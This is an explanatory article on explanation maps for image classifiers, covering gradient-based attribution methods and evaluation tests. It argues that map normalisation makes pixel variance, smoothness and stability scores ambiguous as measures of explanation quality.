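# Smoothness and variance of explanation maps as measures of explanation quality

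## What explanation maps are and why their smoothness is measured

An explanation map is an array with one number for each feature of a neural network's input, scoring how much that feature mattered to one particular output. It is also called a saliency map, attribution map or sensitivity map. For an image classifier, the features are usually pixels, so the array has the shape of the image and people view it as a heatmap. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of trained models understandable, use these maps to check, for example, whether a classifier relies on the object in a photograph or on something next to it.

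Many of these maps look grainy, with bright pixels scattered over the whole image. Researchers therefore measure a map's pixel variance (how widely its values spread) or its roughness (how much neighbouring values differ), and they often treat a lower score as a sign of a better explanation. Whether this is justified depends on how the maps are produced and what "better" means.

### From one image to one map

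Take a photograph of a gazelle, 224 pixels high and 224 wide, and a trained network that computes a score $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$ it knows, where $x$ is the image. The simplest way to explain the gazelle score is to differentiate it with respect to every pixel value:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Each entry is the rate at which the gazelle score would change if that pixel value changed slightly. Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman computed maps of this kind in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). They are usually called plain or "vanilla" gradients. A colour image has three values per pixel, which makes 150,528 derivatives here. Drawing the map requires merging the three channels and deciding how to treat negative values. In *SmoothGrad* (2017), Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large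 collection of labelled photographs, but they thought the sign was worth keeping for white handwritten digits on black.

A derivative describes only the immediate surroundings of the input, and this can hide an important feature altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$ the output rises from 0 to 1. But the function is flat beyond $x=1$, so the derivative at 2 is zero and the only input there is gets no credit. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any signal (for images, usually an all-black picture), to the actual input:

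$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's output and $i$ is the index of an input value. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the integral is one half, the factor in front is 2, and the input receives a credit of 1. In general, the credits over all inputs sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. A sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral in practice, which Sundararajan and colleagues found enough to approximate it within 5%. They also proved that, among methods that integrate along a path, theirs is the only one that gives equal credit to inputs that play identical roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, cautions that uniqueness proofs like this one fix the class of methods and the path in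 advance.

With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero at every black pixel, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. Smilkov and colleagues point out that multiplying any map by the image can also add an edge from the photograph where the underlying gradients have none.

SmoothGrad, their own method, leaves the network as it is and changes the points at which one takes the gradient. The user adds random Gaussian noise to the image, computes the map, repeats this $n$ times and averages:

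$$\mathrm{SG}_c(x) = \frac{M_c(x + \epsilon_1) + M_c(x + \epsilon_2) + \dots + M_c(x + \epsilon_n)}{n}$$

Each $\epsilon$ is a fresh array of noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. A $\sigma$ of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values looked best to them, and they saw little further change beyond 50 noisy copies. The average approximates the gradient of a locally blurred version of the class score. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the user gives up a little local precision and gets a much clearer map. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) sorts the many later variants into those that add noise and those that alter backpropagation, the layer-by-layer procedure for computing gradients.

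Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from a different place in the network. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier produces a stack of small grids $A^k$, called feature maps, each of which records where in the picture the layer responded to some pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over each grid to obtain a weight, then adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

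$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

$Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. For the classifiers VGG and AlexNet, Grad-CAM produces a 14 by 14 grid of 196 numbers, which software enlarges by interpolation to cover the photograph's 50,176 pixels. Much of the smoothness of a Grad-CAM heatmap comes from that enlargement.

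### True to the model, or easy to read

These methods give visibly different maps for the same image and the same score, so users need a way to choose between them. Selvaraju and colleagues distinguished two criteria. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is how well a map reflects what the model's output depends on. Interpretability is how easily a person can understand the map. They expected a trade-off between the two, because a fully faithful explanation would be a complete description of the network, which nobody could read.

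They also measured faithfulness and readability separately. For faithfulness, they compared each map with an occlusion map, made by masking patches of the image in turn and recording how far the score moves. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Grad-CAM's correlation was clearly higher, but both were weak. For readability, they showed maps to 43 online workers and asked which of two objects in the picture each map was about. The workers named the right object 53.33% of the time with Deconvolution, an older method, and only 44.44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation, although the researchers themselves found the Guided Backpropagation maps more pleasing to look at.

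A map can also look wrong when it is faithful to the model. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, explained a network's label "chocolate sauce" and got a map that highlighted the spoon on the plate, not the jar full of sauce. They then blotted out regions by hand and found that hiding the spoon lowered the label's score more than hiding the jar did. They guessed that the training pictures for that class contained more spoons than jars. A viewer who expected the jar would have rated the map poorly even though it accurately showed what the network used.

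The same difficulty affects localisation, the measure of how far a map's high values fall on the object that a human annotator has marked. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, put the case of a classifier that recognises cars partly by the road beneath them: a map that shows the road loses points for being right. (Stability is a different property again, namely how little a map changes when the input, the settings or the training run changes slightly.) They wanted a test that leaves human expectations out, and proposed two. The deletion test runs as follows:

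1. Run the network on the intact image and note the probability of the class.
2. Rank the pixels from the highest map value to the lowest.
3. Set the next batch of pixels in the ranking to zero, run the network again and note the probability.
4. Repeat step 3 until the whole image is blank.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

If the map ranks the pixels well, the probability drops sharply early on and the area is small. The insertion test instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, and a large area indicates a good ranking.

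The insertion test starts from a blurred canvas because the classifier may mistake an oval region on a plain canvas for a balloon. Blurring lessens that risk because it leaves no sharp edges. The deletion test doesn't use blurring because it removes too little: a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings. On ImageNet, with the widely used classifier ResNet50, Petsiuk and colleagues report a deletion score of 0.1232 and an insertion score of 0.6766 for Grad-CAM. Their own method, RISE, which averages thousands of random masks weighted by the network's response to the masked image, scored 0.1076 and 0.7267.

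Both tests are open to dispute. Sundararajan and colleagues had already objected to an earlier test of this type that the score may fall simply because the network has never seen images altered in this way. They found no empirical test that could distinguish the effects of the alteration from faults in the model or the explanation method, so they turned to axioms. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts far from it. It also reports that sharper maps tend to score better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion, so the scores depend partly on the shape of the map. Both tests nevertheless involve running the model, whereas a smoothness score can be computed from the map alone, without knowing which network produced it or whether a network produced it at all.

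### How smoothness became a goal

Two papers from the spring of 2017 started from the same complaint about plain gradients. Fong and Vedaldi called the maps diffuse, with strong responses where the image held no obvious information. They replaced the gradient with a search for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score drop. A mask $m$ assigns each pixel a value between 1 (keep) and 0 (delete), and the search minimises

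$$\lambda\,\lVert \mathbf{1} - m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x_0; m))$$

where $\Phi(x_0; m)$ is the image after deletion, $f_c$ is the class score and $\lambda$ sets the price of each deleted pixel. To compare methods they rescaled every map to the range from 0 to 1, cut it off at a series of thresholds, drew the tightest box around what remained, blurred the contents of the box and ran the network again. For each level of suppression, from 80% to 99% of the score, they then looked for the smallest box that achieved it, and on average their own maps gave the smallest. Compactness in this experiment was always compactness for a given effect on the model.

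Fong and Vedaldi added a smoothness penalty because their search otherwise found intricate masks that exploited quirks of the network. One such mask made the classifier fail by drawing structured swirls along the rim of a cup. The penalty was on total variation, the sum of differences between neighbouring values, since a mask with a simple, regular structure is less likely to exploit such quirks. They also wanted masks to resemble natural changes to an image. They did not say the penalty was meant to make masks more legible, though they hoped that simpler explanations in general would be easier to interpret.

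Smilkov and colleagues started from the observation that gradient maps are "visually noisy" and highlight pixels that seem randomly selected to a human eye. They said it cannot be ruled out in advance that these scattered pixels really are central to the network's decision. But they conjectured that the derivative fluctuates sharply over tiny distances and that most of the fluctuation is meaningless. As evidence, they moved an image a very short way in a random direction and plotted the derivative for a single pixel along the way. The images at the two ends looked identical and the network classified every image in between correctly, yet the derivative varied widely compared with the largest entry in the gradient. They reasoned that a local average should therefore be more informative than the value at any single point.

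They acknowledged that they had no ground truth to check the result against. They judged the maps by eye on a sample of 200 images, looking at whether the highlights stayed on the object and whether maps for two different objects in one picture differed. One of their suggestions for later work was to train networks with a penalty on large differences between the derivatives of neighbouring pixels, to make the maps more coherent.

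*Calibrate to Interpret* (Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefov, 2022) requires a good explanation map to be faithful, robust and visually coherent. It explains visual coherence by saying that smoothly varying maps are easier to understand because they tend to pick out structures that people recognise. To test whether maps had become more "human-friendly", the paper splits each one into foreground and background and computes its total variation, without involving human readers.

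*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, examined 1,459 papers and drew its metrics from 362 of them. In the accompanying online catalogue, DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists two measures under one heading: the area of the smallest box around the thresholded map, which it credits to Fong and Vedaldi, and the sum of absolute differences between neighbouring values, which it credits to Saifullah and colleagues (2024). DFKI includes the second because a more continuous map "is often easier to understand", and a higher sum indicates a more fragmented and less interpretable map. The catalogue's version of the box measure uses only the map, whereas Fong and Vedaldi also blurred the box and computed a new network score.

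### The argument for the proxy

None of this yet amounts to a claim about faithfulness. The catalogue entry is about understanding, and so is the remark in *Calibrate to Interpret*, which tests faithfulness separately by deletion. Smilkov and colleagues went further when they suggested that their smoothed maps might also reflect better how the network classifies. To get from a low variance or roughness score to a better explanation in that stronger sense, one needs something like the following argument:

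1. The numbers compare like with like, so that a difference between two scores comes from the maps and not from the scale on which each happens to be drawn.
2. A lower number means a cleaner or more focused map.
3. The roughness that a method removed was not part of the model's behaviour.
4. A map that scores well is therefore more faithful to the model.

Someone who only wants a legible picture needs only the first two premises, provided that people do read smooth maps more easily, which experiments with readers would have to test. The third premise is about the network, and inspecting the map cannot settle it. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that one can accept the case for legibility and reject the rest. They hold that people need simple explanations and that, for maps, simplicity amounts to smoothness.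 But they also hold that the usual smoothing methods explain a surrogate, an altered and smoother function, in place of the network, which makes the explanations less faithful to the network.

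## Why maps are normalised, and what each method discards

Multiply every value in an explanation map by a positive number $c$. The pixels keep their order, so the deletion and insertion tests, which use only the ranking, give the same scores as before. But the pixel variance, the average squared distance of the values from their mean, changes by the square of the factor:

$$\mathrm{Var}(cA) = c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(A)$$

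Dividing every value in an explanation map by ten divides its variance by a hundred but doesn't change the pixels' relative importance.

Such factors can arise for trivial reasons. If a programmer stores pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, and adjusts the network to match, every value in a plain gradient map becomes 255 times smaller and the variance 65,025 times smaller, although the classifier behaves exactly as before. Integrated Gradients is not affected by this change, because its factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ becomes 255 times larger and cancels it. But its values still depend on whether the output is a raw class score, which has no upper limit, or a probability. Grad-CAM's values depend on the size of the activations in the last convolutional layer. Raw variances from different methods are therefore in different units and can't be meaningfully compared. *Challenges in explaining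 deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) plots the pixel values that several methods gave for a single image of a barley grain, and each method had its own scale.

Merging the colour channels changes the numbers even earlier. For a pixel with the values 3, −3 and 0 in its three channels, the mean is 0, the maximum is 3 and the root mean square is 2.45. Tětková and colleagues compared four of these rules and found that none was clearly best on measures of explanation quality. They advise choosing the rule first, based on what the map should mean, because some rules discard the sign.

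### Eight ways to rescale a map

Let $a_i$ be the value at pixel $i$, $N$ the number of pixels, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ the mean and standard deviation of the map. All eight normalisations below discard the map's overall scale, and four also discard something else.

| Normalisation | New value of pixel $i$ | Keeps | Also loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | $\dfrac{a_i-\min a}{\max a-\min a}$ | Ranking, relative size of gaps | Zero, sign, ratios |
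| Maximum-absolute | $\dfrac{a_i}{\max_j \lvert a_j\rvert}$ | Zero, sign, ranking, ratios | Nothing |
| Sum | $\dfrac{a_i}{\sum_j \lvert a_j\rvert}$ | Zero, sign, ranking, ratios | Nothing |
| Unit-length | $\dfrac{a_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}}$ | Zero, sign, ranking, ratios | Nothing |
| Z-score | $\dfrac{a_i-\mu}{\sigma}$ | Ranking, relative size of gaps | Zero, sign, ratios |
| Second-moment | $\dfrac{a_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j a_j^2}}$ | Zero, sign, ranking, ratios | Nothing |
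| Percentile | $a_i/q$, limited to the range −1 to 1, where $q$ is a high percentile of the absolute values | Zero, sign, ratios below the limit | Differences among the largest values |
| Rank | $\dfrac{r_i-1}{N-1}$, where $r_i$ is the pixel's position counting from the smallest | Ranking | Zero, sign, all relative sizes |

Z-scoring sets the variance of every map to 1, so pixel variance can no longer distinguish between maps. Rank normalisation also gives every map of $N$ pixels the same variance if no two pixels tie, because it replaces their values with the same evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. That variance is $(N+1)/(12(N-1))$, or about one twelfth for a real image. Roughness can still differ after either step, because it depends on where the values are in the image.

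Second-moment scaling leaves a variance of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$. This is 1 for a map with zero mean. For other maps it measures how large the mean is relative to the spread, which is rarely what someone measuring variance wants to know.

Two of the divisors, the sum and the length, grow with the number of pixels. Suppose software enlarges a 14 by 14 Grad-CAM grid to 224 by 224 by repeating each cell 256 times. The picture, its maximum and its average squared value stay the same, but the sum becomes 256 times larger and the length 16 times larger. The variance is therefore 65,536 times lower than on the small grid after sum normalisation, and 256 times lower after unit-length normalisation.

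Some software divides by the signed sum instead of the sum of absolute values. For Integrated Gradients, completeness means that the signed sum equals the change in the network's output, so each normalised value is a pixel's share of that change. If positive and negative values nearly cancel, the division inflates all the values, and if the sum is negative, it flips every sign.

Unlike the other divisions, min-max has the weakness of always stretching a map to the full range, even when the map is almost flat. For example, the values (10, 10, 10, 10, 12) become (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), which raises the last pixel's share of the total importance from 23% to 100%.

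### What one extreme pixel does

Min-max normalisation turns the map (−2, 0, 2, 4, 6) into (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1), so the five pixel values stay evenly spaced. Now suppose only the last pixel changes, from 6 to 96.

| Normalisation | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 96 | 1,448 |
| Min-max | 0 | 0.020 | 0.041 | 0.061 | 1 | 0.151 |
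| Maximum-absolute | −0.021 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.042 | 1 | 0.157 |
| Z-score | −0.578 | −0.526 | −0.473 | −0.420 | 1.997 | 1 |
| Second-moment | −0.047 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.093 | 2.233 | 0.784 |
| Percentile (75th) | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.340 |
| Rank | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.125 |

Under min-max, the first four pixels now lie within 0.061 of each other. Their variance is 150 times lower than it was before the last pixel changed, although their original values are the same. On a screen they would all look black. Min-max has also moved the zero. The second pixel, which had no importance, now has a small positive value, and the first, which counted against the class, now has the value 0.

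Z-scoring moves the zero further, so the third and fourth pixels, which counted in favour of the class, now have negative values. Percentile scaling keeps the middle of the map readable but makes the fourth and fifth pixels equal, although one was 24 times the other. (The 75th percentile suits a map of five pixels; the 99th is more usual for real images.) Rank normalisation produces exactly the numbers that min-max gave for the map without the extreme value, so a reader cannot tell that there was an extreme value.

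The flattening can affect a published comparison. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) compared six methods, including its own, ERIG, and an older one, IDGI. Like Integrated Gradients, both move from a baseline to the image in small steps. At each step they divide the change in the network's output among the pixels. IDGI makes the shares proportional to the squared gradients, and ERIG makes them more even. On the image classifier ResNet101, their insertion scores were almost the same, 0.4923 for IDGI and 0.4893 for ERIG.

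For localisation, Myana and colleagues rescaled each map to the range from 0 to 1, kept the pixels above a threshold, and measured their overlap with the outline of the object (the area common to both, divided by the area that either covers). They averaged the overlap over thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, which gave 0.1617 for ERIG and 0.0212 for IDGI. They explain that IDGI puts most of its importance on a few isolated, extremely large values, which they regard as noise. That may be right, but if the largest value sets the scale, isolated spikes lead to a low overlap even when they all lie on the object, because few other pixels reach even the lowest threshold. The overlap score alone can't distinguish a map with its peaks in the wrong place from one with its peaks in the right place and everything else flattened.

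### Scaling for display and scaling for comparison

Dividing a map by its maximum makes it suitable for display, because the values fall in a fixed range and the eye can tell the colours apart. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that comparing maps numerically requires a different divisor. They wanted to measure how much randomising part of the network changes a map, and earlier work had divided each map by its largest absolute value before making this comparison.

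They object that the maximum is unstable. As one draws more values from a normal distribution, the average settles but the maximum keeps growing. On average, the largest of 196 draws lies about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 50,176 draws about 4.2. Dividing by the maximum therefore adds random variation to every distance computed afterwards.

Binder and colleagues divide by the square root of the average squared value instead, which is second-moment scaling. They considered the standard deviation, the more familiar choice, and rejected it because it measures distance from the mean. The mean of a gradient map has no particular meaning for the prediction. Zero does have a meaning, since it marks the pixels that, according to the method, contribute nothing. After second-moment scaling every map has the same average squared distance from zero, and the expected squared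 difference between two maps $A$ and $B$ becomes

$$2 - 2\,\frac{E[AB]}{\sqrt{E[A^2]\,E[B^2]}}$$

where $E$ stands for the average. This is 0 for two maps with the same pattern and 4 for a map and its negative, whatever scales they started from. Without scaling, the expected squared difference includes the variance of each map, so a method with larger values would appear to change more.

In a large map, second-moment scaling dilutes the influence of outliers but doesn't remove it. In a map of 224 by 224 pixels, a single pixel would have to be 224 times the typical size to double the average squared value, which would shrink all the other pixels by a factor of 1.4. Under maximum scaling, the same pixel would shrink the others about fiftyfold if the previous maximum was 4.2 times the typical size. The drawback of second-moment scaling is that the scaled values have no upper limit. In Quantus,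 a software library for evaluating explanations, it is meant for comparing distances between methods, not for drawing pictures.

Maps can also be scaled either separately or as a set. Tětková and colleagues faced this choice when they needed to show people maps from networks trained to detect two defects in barley, a fungal infection and missing husk. If each map is divided by its own maximum, every map contains a pixel in the darkest colour. Suppose the peak value is 0.5 for one grain and 0.005 for another. Dividing each map by its own peak makes both peaks 1, so the maps look equally strong. Dividing both maps by 0.5 makes the peaks 1 and 0.01, so the second map looks almost blank. Tětková and colleagues hold that magnitudes from a single method should be comparable across images, so they use one divisor for the whole set. They chose the 99th percentile because, if they used the maximum,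 a single outlier in one image would darken or fade the whole set.

The choice affects which variances can still be compared. A common divisor changes every variance by the same factor, so the ratio between two images' variances stays the same. If the two barley maps had the same pattern, their variances would still differ by a factor of 10,000 with a common divisor, but would be equal if each map were scaled separately. But a common divisor depends on which images are in the set, and it works only within one method.

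To average maps from different methods, Tětková and colleagues first gave them all the same distribution. They replaced each map's values with values from a standard normal distribution, preserving the pixels' rank order, and then averaged the maps pixel by pixel. This is rank normalisation with different target values, and it moves the zero in the same way, so half of the pixels become negative even if the original map had no negative values. On many measures, the averaged map did better than a method picked at random. In their overall ranking of 14 entries, it came ninth for the fungal infection and seventh for missing husk. They suspect these rankings are partly due to missing results.

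A benchmark from August 2026 discards even more information to make maps comparable. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 explanation methods on eight image classifiers. One was a convolutional network, and the others were transformers or hybrids, which cut the image into patches and exchange information between them. Before measuring anything, the researchers took the absolute value of each map and applied min-max. They did this because the methods differ vastly in scale, and because gradient maps have signs while Grad-CAM maps are never negative. They wanted their measures to reflect where the importance lies, not arbitrary differences in scale.

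On the five-pixel map, their procedure gives (0.021, 0, 0.021, 0.042, 1). The first and third pixels are now equal, although the first counted against the class and the third counted for it. Losing the sign can change a test result. According to Binder and colleagues, Integrated Gradients failed a test of sensitivity to randomised network weights on absolute values but passed it on signed ones. Taking absolute values first does have an advantage for gradient maps. They nearly always contain a pixel close to zero, so min-max subtracts almost nothing and zero stays in place. But Attention Rollout, one of the 13 methods, adds up attention weights that are all positive. Its smallest value is above zero, and subtracting it makes the map more concentrated. The benchmark measures concentration with a Gini-type index, so this increase is wrongly counted as a property of the method.

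Scaling each map also does not prevent extreme cases from distorting an average over many images. For VarGrad, a method that maps how much the gradient varies under added noise, the average instability score was 0.607 on the convolutional network and 73.493 on Swin-B, a transformer. A few extreme cases inflate the second figure, and Nishankar and colleagues recommend using the median there.

### A stability lead with and without scale

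ERIG shows how much can depend on scale when nobody normalises. At each step on the way from baseline to image, the share of pixel $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient and $\tau$ is a setting, the temperature, for which Myana and colleagues chose 3. The higher the temperature, the more equal the shares.

For both ERIG and IDGI, the values of a map add up to the total change in the network's output. If that change is 1 and all of it goes to a single input value, the map's length (the square root of the sum of its squared values) is 1. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, the length is 0.0026. Two maps with the same total can therefore differ in length by a factor of almost 400.

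This matters for maximum sensitivity, the largest distance that a map moves when the image changes slightly. Multiplying all maps by $c$ multiplies every such distance by $c$. Relative input stability divides the distance by the length of the original map, and the change in the image by the length of the image, so $c$ cancels. In the comparison on ResNet101, lower values mean more stable maps on both measures:

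| Method | Maximum sensitivity | Relative input stability |
|---|---|---|
| ERIG | 0.000086 | 1.066 |
| IDGI | 0.0100 | 18.653 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.1391 | 102.340 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.1750 | 12.498 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.3723 | 88.373 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.6872 | 30.295 |

ERIG is about 116 times more stable than the next-best method on maximum sensitivity, which is unscaled, and about 12 times more stable on relative input stability, which is scaled. The next-best method differs between the two measures, but ERIG's lead over IDGI also shrinks from 116-fold to 17.5-fold, and its lead over Integrated Gradients shrinks from about 8,000-fold to 28-fold. Some of the other methods change places. IDGI is 17.5 times more stable than Blur Integrated Gradients on maximum sensitivity but 1.5 times less stable on relative input stability.

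Every method uses the same protocol for perturbing the image, so the shrinkage must come from the lengths of the maps. If we treat the averages as coming from one typical image, ERIG's maps are roughly six to seven times shorter than IDGI's. Scale does not explain the remaining 17.5-fold lead. Dividing by length is an imperfect correction, however, because ERIG's evened-out shares produce a constant background, which adds to a map's length but not to its movement.

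The two measures disagree on one other network, a transformer that Myana and colleagues tested on photographs of cats and dogs. Of the six methods, ERIG had the best maximum sensitivity (0.0064, against 0.0105 for IDGI) but the worst relative input stability (25.986, against 9.854 for Blur Integrated Gradients).

The same caution applies to LINV, the noise score that they introduce, where higher means cleaner. LINV is $-\log_{10}(\sigma^2)$, with $\sigma^2$ now standing for a noise variance that they estimate from variation within small areas of the map. Dividing the map by 10 divides $\sigma^2$ by 100:

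$$-\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{100}\right) = -\log_{10}(\sigma^2) + 2$$

Dividing every value in a map by 10 raises its LINV by 2, and Myana and colleagues acknowledge that LINV is not scale-normalised. On ResNet101, ERIG scores 16.81 on the convolution-based version of LINV, SmoothGrad 10.14 and IDGI 9.43. If ERIG's maps have a norm 6.6 times smaller than IDGI's, that accounts for about 1.6 of the 7.4 points between them, so most of the gap must have another source.

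They also propose LINV as a substitute for stability measures that takes less computation, since it requires only one map per image. Across six methods and six networks, its rank correlation with maximum sensitivity was at least 0.91. Its correlation with relative input stability was between 0.52 and 0.55, falling to between 0.17 and 0.23 when ERIG was excluded. They note that the weaker agreement fits the difference in scaling. This also weakens the case for LINV as a substitute, because a method whose maps have smaller values automatically does better on both LINV and maximum sensitivity, which may explain some of the high correlation. A version that divides the noise variance by the map's average squared value, $-\log_{10}(\sigma^2/E[A^2])$, would not change under rescaling.

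## Whether low pixel variance means a focused explanation

For a map of $N$ values with mean $\mu$, the formula for pixel variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i-\mu)^2$$

Pixel variance, which is different from the noise variance that Myana and colleagues use for LINV, does not depend on where the pixels are. Randomly shuffling a map's pixels would scatter a bright patch on a gazelle into specks across the photograph but leave the variance unchanged. Pixel variance can therefore at most measure concentration, which is how much of the map's total importance sits on a few pixels. Even then, a low variance can mean high or low concentration, depending on how the map is normalised.

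### A map with two values

Suppose a fraction $q$ of the pixels has the same positive value $h$ and the rest are zero. The following derivation needs only the definition of variance and doesn't come from a published paper. The mean is $qh$ and the average squared value is $qh^2$, so

$$\mathrm{Var} = qh^2 - (qh)^2 = h^2\,q(1-q)$$

Normalisation determines $h$. Min-max scaling makes it 1, sum scaling makes it $1/(qN)$, and second-moment scaling makes it $1/\sqrt{q}$. The three variances are therefore $q(1-q)$, $(1-q)/(qN^2)$ and $1-q$. For a map of 100 by 100 pixels, so that $N$ is 10,000, they are:

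| Pixels that are "on" | Min-max | Sum | Second-moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0099 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.10 |

When the bright region covers less than half of the image, low variance means a focused map under min-max scaling but a diffuse one under sum or second-moment scaling. The 1% map has the lowest variance under min-max scaling, while the 90% map has the lowest under the other two.

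Min-max variance is ambiguous. It rises until half the pixels are lit and then falls, so a map with a tenth of its pixels lit has the same variance as one with a tenth of them dark. It also approaches zero as the map empties. Min-max scaling would divide zero by zero on a completely blank map. Code that avoids this by adding a tiny constant to the divisor leaves the map blank, so its variance is zero, the lowest possible score.

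Real maps usually have some faint importance everywhere. If every dark pixel in the 1% map is given a tenth of the brightness of the lit ones, the bright region holds only 9% of the total importance instead of all of it. Min-max scaling subtracts this background and returns the old map, so the variance is still 0.0099. Under sum scaling, the variance drops to about 1/147 of its former value.

### Blurring one bright pixel

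Another calculation from the definitions shows that the effect of blur depends on the normalisation in the same way. The calculation starts with a map of 10,000 pixels in which one pixel, away from the edge, has the value 1 and the rest are 0. The variance of this map is 0.0001 under both min-max and sum scaling, because its maximum and its sum are both 1.

A 3 by 3 box blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its eight neighbours. The bright pixel becomes a square of nine pixels, each with the value 1/9. The sum is still 1, so sum scaling changes nothing, and the variance falls to 0.000011, about a ninth of what it was before the blur. If software then applies min-max scaling again, for example to display the map, all nine pixels become 1 and the variance rises to 0.0009, about nine times what it was before the blur.

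Using the same two maps, one researcher could thus report that blurring reduced the variance ninefold, and another that blurring increased it ninefold. Under second-moment scaling, the variance barely changes, from 0.9999 to 0.9991.

### The Gini index and entropy

Researchers who want to measure concentration mostly use the Gini index or entropy. Economists use the Gini index for the inequality of incomes. For a map, one takes absolute values, sorts them from smallest to largest, writes $a_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th smallest, and computes the index, here in the form given by Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller is Better*:

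$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{a_{(k)}}{\sum_j a_j}\cdot\frac{N-k+0.5}{N}$$

The Gini index $G$ is 0 if all pixels are equal and close to 1 if one pixel holds the entire total. In the four-pixel map (0, 1, 1, 8), the pixels' shares of the total are 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The formula multiplies these shares by 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, which gives 0, 0.0625, 0.0375 and 0.1. These add up to 0.2, so $G = 1 - 2 \times 0.2 = 0.6$.

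Entropy uses the same shares, $p_i = |a_i|/\sum_j |a_j|$, and runs in the opposite direction:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy of the normalized pixel values is 0 if only one pixel is nonzero and $\ln N$ if all $N$ pixels are equal. For (0, 1, 1, 8) it is 0.64, out of a maximum of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$.

Sum-scaled variance is a concentration measure too. For a map without negative values, it can be written with the same shares:

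$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_i p_i^2 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

If $K$ pixels share the importance equally, $\sum p_i^2$ is $1/K$. For an uneven map, $1/\sum p_i^2$ can serve as an effective number of pixels, which one can also call $K$. Sum-scaled variance is high when $K$ is small. Second-moment variance equals $1-K/N$, so the two always put maps of the same size in the same order. The measures compare as follows on five small maps:

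| Map | Gini index | Entropy | Sum-scaled variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 10) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.188 |
| (0, 1, 1, 8) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.103 |
| (1, 1, 1, 7) | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.068 |
| (0, 0, 5, 5) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.063 |
| (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) | 0 | 1.39 | 0 |

Variance, the Gini index and entropy agree except on how to rank (1, 1, 1, 7) and (0, 0, 5, 5). Variance squares the shares, so the single large value makes (1, 1, 1, 7) the more concentrated map. By the Gini index and entropy, (0, 0, 5, 5) is more concentrated, because half of its pixels are zero.

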